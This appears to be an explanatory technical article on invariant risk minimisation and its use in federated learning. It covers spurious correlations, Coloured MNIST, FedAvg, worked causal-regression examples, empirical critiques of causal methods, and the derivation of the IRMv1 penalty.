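# Invariant risk minimisation in federated learning and the problem of spurious correlations

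## Spurious correlations, environments and federated training

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that the model relies only on patterns that hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to address models that do well on their training data but badly elsewhere. Federated learning trains one model across many participants, such as phones or hospitals, without collecting their data in one place. IRM is relevant to federated learning because each participant is already a separate source of data, often with its own equipment and population.

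### Empirical risk minimisation

A supervised model is a function $f$ that takes an input $X$, say a photograph, and returns a prediction of a label $Y$, say the animal in it. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake. The risk of the model is its expected loss on data from one distribution:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Nobody has the whole distribution, so the risk cannot be computed exactly. Ordinary training instead minimises the average loss over all the training examples, whatever their source. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It assumes that the model will be used on examples from the same distribution as the training examples, in which case a low average loss on enough training data is good evidence of a low risk. When that assumption fails, the training loss may be a poor guide to the risk, but ERM has no other criterion for choosing between patterns.

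Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate spurious correlations with pictures of cows and camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture, and most of the camel pictures show desert. A network can reach a low training error by labelling green backgrounds as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that background colour is a very easy signal to use and that using it barely hurts the loss. Cows on sand are too rare in the training set to raise the loss much.

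The cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), in which a commercial image tagger recognised cows on an Alpine pasture but missed them, or described them only vaguely, on a beach. The researchers then measured the effect with camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. Their classifier misidentified the animal in 19% of images from locations it had seen in training and in 41% of images from new locations in the same region. The mix of species was similar in both groups of locations, so it probably does not explain the difference. Cropping the images to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double, so background does not fully explain the difference either.

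### Environments and the two kinds of feature

An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a place, a time or an institution. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine cow pictures from two countries, where 80% of the cows in the first and 90% in the second stand on green pasture. The link between "cow" and "green" is strong in both countries but differs in strength, whereas the shape of a cow is the same in both. Green background is a spurious feature here, meaning that its relation to the label changes between environments, while shape is an invariant feature, meaning that its relation to the label stays the same in every environment.

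*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which may exist in the data without the model using it, from shortcut learning, in which the model relies on that correlation.

Out-of-distribution generalisation is good performance on data from environments unlike those seen in training. Arjovsky and colleagues make this precise as a worst case. Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ for the set of all environments the model might face, most of which contributed no training data. The quantity to keep small is

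$$R^{OOD}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f)$$

A model that relies on green grass to recognise cows does badly by this measure if the set includes even one country where cows live on sand.

Engineers usually pool and shuffle their data before training, which discards evidence that could help identify spurious correlations. MNIST, a widely used collection of greyscale handwritten digits, deliberately mixes handwriting collected from different writers under different conditions, so that the training and test sets contain similar blends of writers. In the cow example, with equal numbers of pictures from each country, 85% of the pooled cows stand on green. Any random half of the pool also has about 85%, so the link looks stable across random splits. The difference between 80% in one country and 90% in the other is visible only if someone has recorded which country each picture came from.

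### Hospitals with different scanners

Suppose several hospitals want one model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Each has fixed machines in the radiology department and portable ones that staff wheel to patients too ill to move. Portable images will then be correlated with pneumonia, more strongly in some hospitals than in others, depending on how each uses its machines. The signs of infection in the lung are the invariant feature, and the traces a machine leaves on its images are the spurious one.

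Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a similar pattern in 158,323 real X-rays. Within Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable machines from different manufacturers. A network told the two departments' test images apart without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

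The differences between institutions were far larger. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of test images from either. The researchers scored their models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking patients by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A model trained on images from both institutions reached 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

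A good deal of the 0.931 came from telling the training institutions apart, since the same model scored only 0.805 and 0.733 when tested on each one separately. In a second experiment, which isolates the cause better, Zech and colleagues drew training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. When the two institutions had equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on them together and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two together and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data held only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the scores there have wide margins of error, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is well beyond them.

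Newer work finds the same entanglement in other organs. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, studied liver scans from three machines on which cirrhosis made up 38%, 61% and 52% of the cases. Every representation they tested (the features a model computes from an image before classifying it) revealed which scanner had produced the image. How strongly a representation revealed the scanner did not predict how well the model worked on a new one, which supports the distinction between a correlation in the data and a model's reliance on it. Sometimes the difference between sites is visible to the naked eye. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows microscope images of lymph-node tissue from two hospitals, one set pinkish and the other more purple.

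### Coloured MNIST and the two-bit model

With real scans, nobody knows for certain which features are spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore built Coloured MNIST, a task in which the answer is known because they put it there. The recipe for each image is short:

1. Give the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model must predict.
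3. Copy the final label to get a colour code, and flip the code with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The second step creates the difficulty. It caps what anyone can achieve from the shape of the digit at 75%. Colour depends on the label after the flip, so in training it is the better guide. At test the relation turns round, and colour disagrees with the label nine times in ten. The accuracy of the two obvious rules follows directly, taking the two training environments to be of equal size:

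| Rule | Training, 0.1 | Training, 0.2 | Training, pooled | Test, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Predict from digit | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A model could also combine colour and digit, and the digit might correct the errors that colour causes. Kamath and colleagues reduced the task to two binary features so that one can answer such questions by hand. In their two-bit model, the label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature, $X_1$, stands for the digit and differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$. The second, $X_2$, stands for the colour and differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta$. The two features are independent given the label. Each environment is a pair $(\alpha, \beta)$. The training environments are $(0.25, 0.1)$ and $(0.25, 0.2)$, and the test environment is $(0.25, 0.9)$.

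The important case is when the digit and colour conflict, for example when $X_1 = +1$ and $X_2 = -1$. In the pooled training data $\beta$ averages 0.15. Given a label of $+1$, this combination has probability $0.75 \times 0.15 = 0.1125$, since the digit must be right and the colour wrong. Given a label of $-1$, it has probability $0.25 \times 0.85 = 0.2125$. The label therefore matches the colour in $0.2125 / 0.325$, or about 65%, of conflicts. ERM predicts the more likely label, so its prediction always matches the colour and the digit changes only its confidence. In the test environment it is wrong 90% of the time. Kamath and colleagues also give the loss there, measured as half the squared error, as 0.985 for the ERM predictor, 0.375 for the best predictor that uses the digit alone, and 0.5 for one that always returns zero.

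In the hospital example, the digit corresponds to the state of the lung and the colour to the type of machine. The test environment might be a screening service that takes portable machines out to healthy people.

### How federated training works

Hospitals often cannot pool their X-rays for privacy reasons. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning for a similar problem on mobile phones, which hold photographs and typed messages that their owners may not want to upload. The participants, or clients, keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish two common settings. The first typically involves 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals, that are nearly always available.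 The second involves up to ten billion devices, each of which will probably take part only once.

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random subset of clients. Each client computes an update from its own data and returns it. The server averages the updates, weighting each client in proportion to its number of examples, and the next round begins from the new model.

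What the clients compute depends on the algorithm. In FedSGD, client $k$ calculates one gradient, $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, where $w_t$ is the current model and $F_k$ is the average loss on that client's data. With every client taking part, the server then makes a single step of size $\eta$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} g_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples on client $k$ and $n$ is the total. In FedAvg, each client instead takes several steps on its own data, called local steps, and returns the resulting model for averaging. A hospital that goes through its 600 X-rays five times in batches of ten takes 300 local steps in a round. FedSGD is the special case where each client takes one step on its full local dataset.

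Local steps reduce communication, which is the main constraint when clients are phones on slow connections. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with FedAvg than with FedSGD. However, after the first local step the clients no longer share the same model, and each client's model moves towards whatever fits its own data.

In federated training, the data differ from client to client. A phone records the habits of one user, who is not representative of the population, and some people use their phones far more than others. *FL Games* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) lists differences between hospitals in imaging equipment, patients and rates of disease.

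A model can still learn spurious features when its training data stay on separate clients. The usual federated objective, $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$, is the average loss over all examples on all clients, so plain federated training is ERM on the pooled data without physically pooling them. If two hospitals had data that followed the pattern of Coloured MNIST, they would end up with a model that relies on colour. Federated training does, however, preserve the record of which source each example came from, because each example stays with the client that produced it. Shuffling examples between machines in a data centre destroys this record. The weighted average in the federated objective makes no use of it.

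### Clients who took no part in training

In *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) separately measure two gaps in a federated model's performance. The out-of-sample gap is the extra loss on new data from clients who took part in training, and the participation gap is the further loss on clients who did not. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the same division. Yuan and colleagues found participation gaps in all six of their tasks, but the size depended on how the clients differed. The gap was clear when each client held one person's handwriting, and slight when clients differed only in their proportions of each digit.

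Yuan and colleagues assume that new clients come from the same population as the old ones, so the gap should close as more clients join. Out-of-distribution generalisation also requires a model to work on clients from a different population. Even with data from a thousand hospitals, if the machine were a misleading cue between 10% and 20% of the time at each, an ERM model would still learn to rely on it and would still fail at the screening service.

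Gupta and colleagues take up this harder problem by treating each client as an environment. They aim for a model that works for a client that took no part in training, even one whose data fall outside the range that the training clients cover. In their example, hospitals collect mammograms to detect breast cancer. The accidental correlations vary between hospitals, while the features that indicate microcalcifications, small calcium deposits that can be an early sign of the disease, stay the same. *Every Client Is an Environment* (2026) applies the approach to traffic forecasting, with 30 simulated clients and a planted variable whose link to the target varies in strength between clients.

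## What invariant risk minimisation asks for, and which problems meet its conditions

IRM restricts what the model may learn by using the record of which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues split the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The whole model is $w \circ \Phi$. In a neural network, $w$ could be the last layer and $\Phi$ everything before it.

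### The definition and the constrained problem

A representation yields an invariant predictor if one classifier on top of it is the best possible in every environment at once:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e$$

Suppose that several hospitals share a fixed $\Phi$ and that each trains its own last layer on unlimited local data. If the same layer is optimal for all of them, the predictor is invariant. If $\Phi$ passes on traces of the portable X-ray machine, a hospital where portable images are strongly correlated with pneumonia will put more weight on those traces than the others, so the layers will differ.

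A representation that discards everything can also pass this test, provided the label has the same average everywhere. IRM therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk over the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

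The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint for a single candidate $\Phi$ means solving a training problem in each environment, and the outer search must repeat this whenever $\Phi$ changes. This takes too much computation for a neural network, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty.

There is an equivalent condition that is easier to check by hand. For squared error and cross-entropy, the two most common losses, the best classifier returns the expected label given the features. A representation therefore yields an invariant predictor exactly when

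$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every pair of environments and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. In the two-bit model, the expected label given a digit feature of $+1$ is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ in both training environments, so the digit passes. Given a colour feature of $+1$ it is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, so colour fails. Keeping both features fails as well: when they conflict, the label matches the colour 75% of the time in the first environment and 57% in the second.

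### A worked example with a cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues use an example with three variables, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. For example, $X_1$ could be exposure to a disease, $Y$ its severity and $X_2$ a symptom. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, and the task is to predict $Y$ with a linear rule. There are three regressions to try.

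- On $X_1$ alone, the coefficient is 1, because $Y$ is $X_1$ plus independent noise.
- On $X_2$ alone, the coefficient is the covariance of $X_2$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $X_2$, which is $2\sigma^2 / (2\sigma^2 + 1)$.
- On both, $X_1$ leaves only the noise in $Y$ unknown. The difference $X_2 - X_1$ equals that noise plus further noise of variance 1, so the best estimate of it is $k(X_2 - X_1)$ with $k = \sigma^2 / (\sigma^2 + 1)$. The prediction is $(1-k)X_1 + kX_2$.

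| Regression | Coefficients, $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Coefficients, $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Mean squared error in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| On $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| On $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| On $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ keeps its coefficient, but its training error is more than ten times that of the others. Its advantage is in new environments, which may change the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$ in any way but vary the noise in $Y$ only within a finite range. If an environment fixes $X_2$ at one million, a rule with a weight of 0.9 on $X_2$ is wrong by about 900,000, while the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ does no worse than before. Because $X_2$ has no upper limit, $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is the only linear rule whose worst-case risk is finite.

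The IRM constraint picks out this rule from the two training environments. Take any combination $aX_1 + bX_2$ as the representation. The best multiplier to put on it is

$$\frac{(a + 2b)\,\sigma^2}{\left((a+b)^2 + b^2\right)\sigma^2 + b^2}$$

The $b^2$ at the end of the denominator makes the best multiplier depend on $\sigma^2$, unless $b = 0$ or the numerator is zero. If the numerator is zero, the best multiplier is also zero and the rule always predicts zero. The only remaining case is $b = 0$, which is the regression on $X_1$.

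Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all the permitted environments if and only if it uses only the direct causes of $Y$. This holds as long as no environment changes the expected value of $Y$ given its causes.

### Why four other methods miss the answer

ERM pools the two environments. With equal amounts of data from each, it gives the same solution as a single environment with $\sigma^2 = 15$, which is a weight of 1/16 on $X_1$ and 15/16 on $X_2$.

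Worst-case training, also known as robust optimisation, minimises the largest risk among the training environments instead of the average. In this example any useful rule has its larger error where $\sigma^2 = 20$, so the method fits that environment and puts a weight of 20/21 on $X_2$. Some versions first subtract a baseline from each environment's risk so that noisy environments do not dominate. With the variance of $Y$ as the baseline, the method fits the other environment instead, and the weight becomes 10/11. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a worst-case solution is always a solution for some weighted average of the environments' risks. Here, minimising any such average puts a weight of at least 10/11 on $X_2$. The method protects against environments between the training ones, but not against those outside their range.

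A third approach comes from domain adaptation, which prepares a model for a known target environment. This approach learns features that have the same distribution in every environment. The variance of $X_1$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so this requirement rules out the one variable that IRM should keep. Differences in disease rates cause a similar problem. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH differed by 33 percentage points. A classifier with matched features must predict pneumonia equally often at both sites, so its error rates at the two sites add up to at least 33 percentage points. Matching the features separately for each value of the label avoids this problem and could in principle solve Coloured MNIST, but it fails if the mix of digits changes between environments.

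IRM's closest predecessor is invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed in 2016. ICP fits a regression on each subset of the input variables in each environment, and accepts a subset if the regression errors have the same distribution in all environments. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) explains that ICP then returns only the variables that all accepted subsets share. Under certain conditions, these variables are guaranteed to be direct causes of $Y$. In practice, ICP often returns few variables or none, for example when the environments are too alike or a hidden variable affects $Y$.

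In the example, the errors of the regression on $X_1$ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so ICP rejects the correct subset. With both variables, the error variances are 0.91 and 0.95, which are much harder to tell apart in a modest sample. ICP is therefore more likely to accept the wrong subset than the right one. IRM allows the noise to change because it compares only the best predictions. ICP also needs input variables that could plausibly be causes, which single pixels are not. The number of subsets also doubles with each added variable.

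### The conditions for using IRM

The relation between some representation and the label must be the same in every environment. For the hospitals, the same signs in the lung would have to imply the same chance of pneumonia everywhere. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, at every hospital. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the sign has an 81% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai, where the overall rate is 34.2%, but a 9% chance at the NIH, where the rate is 1.2%. The signs of infection are therefore an invariant feature only among hospitals with similar rates of disease, or after a correction for the difference.

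The features from different environments must also overlap. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, give the example of photographs of birds in one environment and sketches in another. If the representation places the two in separate regions, they share no feature values at which to compare the labels, so IRM is of little benefit.

Spurious relations must vary between the training environments, so random halves of one dataset cannot serve as the environments. If colour disagreed with the label 15% of the time in both training environments of Coloured MNIST, IRM would keep colour as a predictor. The number of environments a problem needs depends on the representation.

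The last condition is that the inputs do not fully determine the label. Without the noise in $Y$, the example above has $Y = X_1$ exactly, so $X_2$ adds no information and the pooled regression already finds the weights 1 and 0. Arjovsky and colleagues make this point in the imagined dialogue at the end of their paper. If some model in the chosen class makes no errors, it is optimal in every environment, and ERM can find it given data from enough environments.

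Eric argues that most image classification comes close to this case. People label pictures by what they see in them, so the picture largely determines the label, and the same picture would get the same label anywhere. Irma replies with the example of an X-ray whose label is a biopsy result. The image did not produce that label, and the relation between the two may change from place to place. The source of the labels therefore matters for hospitals considering IRM. A radiologist's reading of the same X-ray is nearly a function of the image, but a laboratory test result is not.

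Even when the inputs determine the label, as with the cows on sand, ERM can fail for lack of data. Irma explains that training tends to settle on the simplest rule that fits, and spurious rules are often simpler. IRM can also fail when the model is too simple for the task. If $Y = X^2$ and $X$ is symmetric around zero, the only invariant linear rule gives $X$ zero weight, even though $X$ is the sole cause of $Y$.

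### How much data each method needs

Ahuja and colleagues compare the two methods mathematically. They begin with covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the expected label given the whole input does not. Both methods then converge on the same, correct predictor. For a large set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate models, the numbers of examples that guarantee a good result are

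$$n_{ERM} = \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2} \log \frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}, \qquad n_{IRM} = \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2} \log \frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

where $L$ is the largest possible loss, $\nu$ is the excess risk one is willing to accept and $\delta$ is the probability of failure. They differ by $(8L^2/\nu^2)\log 2$, which is small beside the total when $|\mathcal{H}|$ is large.

ERM and IRM learn different predictors when the inputs include an anti-causal feature (an effect of the label, such as $X_2$) or when there is a confounder (a hidden common cause of a feature and the label). In these cases ERM converges on the wrong predictor however much data it has. For linear and polynomial models with enough environments, IRM comes within a distance of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right predictor, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated violation of the constraint. The number of examples needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$,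 so halving the distance takes sixteen times as much data.

To test the theory, the researchers made three new versions of Coloured MNIST. In the covariate-shift version, the digit determines the label, and the spurious correlation comes from selecting images whose colour matches the label. In the confounded version, the colour depends on the random event that flips the label instead of on the label. The hybrid version combines the confounded design with the original one, in which the label affects the colour. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method misclassified.

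| Version | ERM, 10,000 examples | IRM, 10,000 examples | ERM, 60,000 examples | IRM, 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 15.8 | 14.8 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| Original (anti-causal) | 74.7 | 60.4 | 72.0 | 32.8 |
| Confounded | 66.9 | 59.3 | 67.6 | 44.9 |
| Hybrid | 62.1 | 51.5 | 59.7 | 32.8 |

The results match the theory, but they also show that IRM needs a lot of data. With 5,000 examples of the original task, IRM's error was 74.9% and ERM's was 75.2%, which is no real difference. Even with 60,000 confounded examples, IRM was only slightly better than guessing. In the covariate-shift version with 1,000 examples, both methods misclassified more than 40% of the test images, although the digit determines the label. This agrees with Irma's warning about small samples, and IRM did little to help there.

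### Do causal features transfer better in practice?

IRM assumes that some relations, typically causal ones, hold in new environments where others break down. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had natural environments, such as different groups of people, and they held back some of the data as a new domain.

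Nastl and Hardt sorted the input variables by causal role, using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. For diabetes, they classed 4 of the 25 variables as causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" variables added plausible causes such as obesity, which can also result from treatment. They classed another 6, including high blood pressure and heart disease, as effects of diabetes. They then trained many kinds of model on each set, about 42,000 models in all for the main results.

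In all 16 tasks, models that used every variable had the highest accuracy in both the training domain and the new one, within the margins of error. The wider set of causal variables did at least as well as the narrower set in every task. When moved to the new domain, causal models lost significantly more accuracy than models that used every variable in seven tasks. Five tasks included variables that were clearly effects of the label, and adding these to the causal variables improved accuracy in the new domain.

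Eight tasks had enough training domains to run IRM and four related methods. None of these five methods beat an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal variables. The researchers also ran ICP on six tasks, and it identified causes in only one.

The narrow causal sets contained little information, which partly explains this result. In two of the hospital tasks they had 5 of the 7,491 variables, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models mostly predicted the more common label. This does not explain the IRM results, since IRM can learn from all the variables. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, but they conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind and that advocates of causal methods should produce real datasets on which the methods work.

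Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that many of the supposedly causal variables did not have a stable relation to the label. They re-examined the income, public health coverage and voting tasks, where the causal models had done especially badly. Many of the variables whose relation to the label changed most were ones that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal or arguably causal, while the relations of many non-causal variables barely changed. Either the classification was wrong or hidden variables interfered. The causal model did perform best in a simulation where the non-causal relations reversed at test time, but that setup guarantees the result. The reply explains why the causal models did badly on the three tasks, but it does not make IRM more useful for them, because IRM has nothing to remove if the non-causal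 relations are stable.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that distribution shift comes mainly from hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. Each US state, for example, has its own eligibility rules for food stamps, so the same household attributes can lead to different outcomes. In one simulation, $Y$ rose with $X$ within every environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data sloped downwards, and IRM also learned a negative relationship. It helped to give the model information about the environment, or variables that stand in for the confounder, which is the opposite of IRM's approach.

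*When Shifts Happen*, a set of slides by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues on the same work, directly compares IRM with an ordinary neural network using all the variables. The ordinary network had an accuracy of 83.6% on familiar data and 73.3% out of distribution, while IRM had 71.2% and 64.9%. IRM's accuracy fell less, but it was still well below the ordinary network's out of distribution.

Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ERM often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. The training environments may not reveal which features are invariant, and even when they do, those features may predict poorly in the environment where the model is used. Causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large. Suppose a new environment in the three-variable example has $\sigma^2 = 10$ but more noise in $X_2$. The pooled ERM rule, with its weight of 15/16 on $X_2$, remains more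 accurate than the invariant rule until the variance of that noise exceeds 11 times its training value.

A new hospital that can label some of its own images can use them to choose between predictors. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues show that a small labelled sample from the target can identify the best of $m$ candidate predictors if the others are clearly worse there. The sample needs on the order of $\log(m)/\Delta$ examples, where $\Delta$ is the gap in risk between the best candidate and the next. If the gap is too small for the sample size, no method can reliably pick the better of the two.

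## How the gradient-norm penalty is built and what it measures

IRMv1 adds one penalty term to the training loss. The term is zero when rescaling the model's output would not lower the loss in any environment. Arjovsky and colleagues derive the term for linear regression and then extend it to neural networks.

### From a constraint to a penalty

They begin by replacing the hard constraint with a cost:

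$$L(\Phi, w) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, D(w, \Phi, e)$$

$D$ measures how far $w$ is from the best classifier for environment $e$, given the representation $\Phi$. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much $D$ counts relative to the ordinary loss. At $\lambda = 0$ only the ordinary loss remains, and minimising it is ERM with equal weight on each environment.

For a linear classifier and squared error, the best classifier in each environment has a formula:

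$$w^e = \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e) Y^e]$$

The obvious choice for $D$ is therefore the squared distance $\|w - w^e\|^2$. The example in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$ shows why this fails. Let the representation pass on $X_1$ unchanged and $X_2$ multiplied by $c$, and let $w = (1, 0)$, so that the prediction is always $X_1$. The penalty should be zero at $c = 0$. For any other $c$ it should be positive, because a classifier fitted to one environment would make use of $X_2$. The squared distance is

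$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\right)^2 \left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right)$$

for every $c$ except zero, where it is zero. As $c$ shrinks, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient on the second feature, so the distance goes to infinity just beside the solution. It also falls as $c$ grows, which rewards a representation for passing on more of $X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues describe it as approaching zero for large $c$. By the formula it levels off at 0.83 in the first environment and 0.91 in the second, but the slope still points the wrong way. Heavy regularisation of the regression did not cure either problem.

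Both faults come from the matrix inverse. Without it, the condition for the best classifier is a set of linear equations, the normal equations, which hold when the prediction errors are uncorrelated with every feature. The replacement penalty measures how badly $w$ violates them:

$$D_{lin}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\, w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e) Y^e] \right\|^2$$

In the example this equals $c^2\sigma^4$, a smooth curve with its minimum at $c = 0$. The values for the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ are:

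| $c$ | Squared distance | Violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

### Removing the rescaling loophole

Training could make the new penalty arbitrarily small without making the model any more invariant. For example, multiplying every feature by 0.01 and the classifier by 100 leaves the predictions unchanged but reduces the violation of the normal equations by a factor of 10,000.

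The loophole exists because many pairs of $\Phi$ and $w$ describe the same predictor. The classifier can undo any invertible change to the features, so one can fix $w$ at some non-zero value and search over $\Phi$ alone. With $w$ fixed, shrinking the features also shrinks the predictions, which raises the ordinary loss. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the solutions approach those of the IRM problem with linear classifiers.

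Any non-zero $w$ will do, so we can choose $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$. This classifier ignores every feature except the first, so the representation only needs to output a single number, and the classifier can be the scalar 1. Arjovsky and colleagues justify using this scalar classifier to check for invariance in linear models in their Theorem 4.

### The condition for linear predictors

Let the predictor be $v \cdot x$, where $v$ is a vector of coefficients, and let the risk in each environment be convex and differentiable. Theorem 4 states that $v$ splits into a linear representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

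$$v \cdot \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e$$

Suppose first that $v = \Phi^\top w$ and $w$ is optimal in environment $e$. Then the derivative of the risk with respect to $w$ is zero, so $\Phi \nabla R^e(v) = 0$. Multiplying by $w^\top$ gives $v \cdot \nabla R^e(v) = 0$. For the converse, take $v \cdot x$ as a one-number representation, with the classifier 1. The derivative of the risk with respect to that classifier is $v \cdot \nabla R^e(v)$. If this is zero, 1 is the optimal classifier because the risk is convex.

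The gradient $\nabla R^e(v)$ shows how to change the coefficients to suit environment $e$ better. The condition allows such improvements as long as none lies along $v$ itself. Adding a new feature or dropping an old one might therefore improve the prediction in each environment, but scaling the whole prediction up or down would not.

With squared error, each environment's condition describes an ellipsoid in the space of coefficients. The ellipsoid passes through the origin and, at the opposite end, through that environment's own least-squares solution. An invariant predictor must lie on every environment's ellipsoid. In the three-variable example, the two ellipses lie one inside the other and touch only at $(1, 0)$, the regression on $X_1$, and $(0, 0)$, the rule that always predicts zero.

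With $m$ environments and $d$ coefficients, the surfaces generally meet in a set of dimension at least $d - m$, so many solutions may remain when there are few environments. This set can consist of separate pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor. The training problem is therefore not convex, and the result can depend on where training starts.

### The final objective

For one-number outputs and half the squared error, the violation of the normal equations is exactly the squared derivative of the risk with respect to a multiplier on the output. That derivative exists for other losses as well, so it gives a penalty for any differentiable model:

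$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2$$

This is IRMv1. The multiplier $w$ stays fixed during training and exists only so the software can differentiate with respect to it. If the model has several outputs, the same multiplier applies to all of them.

For cross-entropy with two classes, the derivative is $\mathbb{E}[(p - Y)h]$, where $h$ is the model's raw score, $p$ is the probability computed from it, and $Y$ is the label, 0 or 1. A negative value means that more confident predictions would lower the loss in that environment, and a positive value means that less confident ones would. Engineers also commonly multiply a finished classifier's scores by a constant to recalibrate it, so that its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. When the penalty is zero, this adjustment would not reduce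 the loss in any training environment. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) reports a related effect on Coloured MNIST, where raising $\lambda$ improved calibration in the unseen environment.

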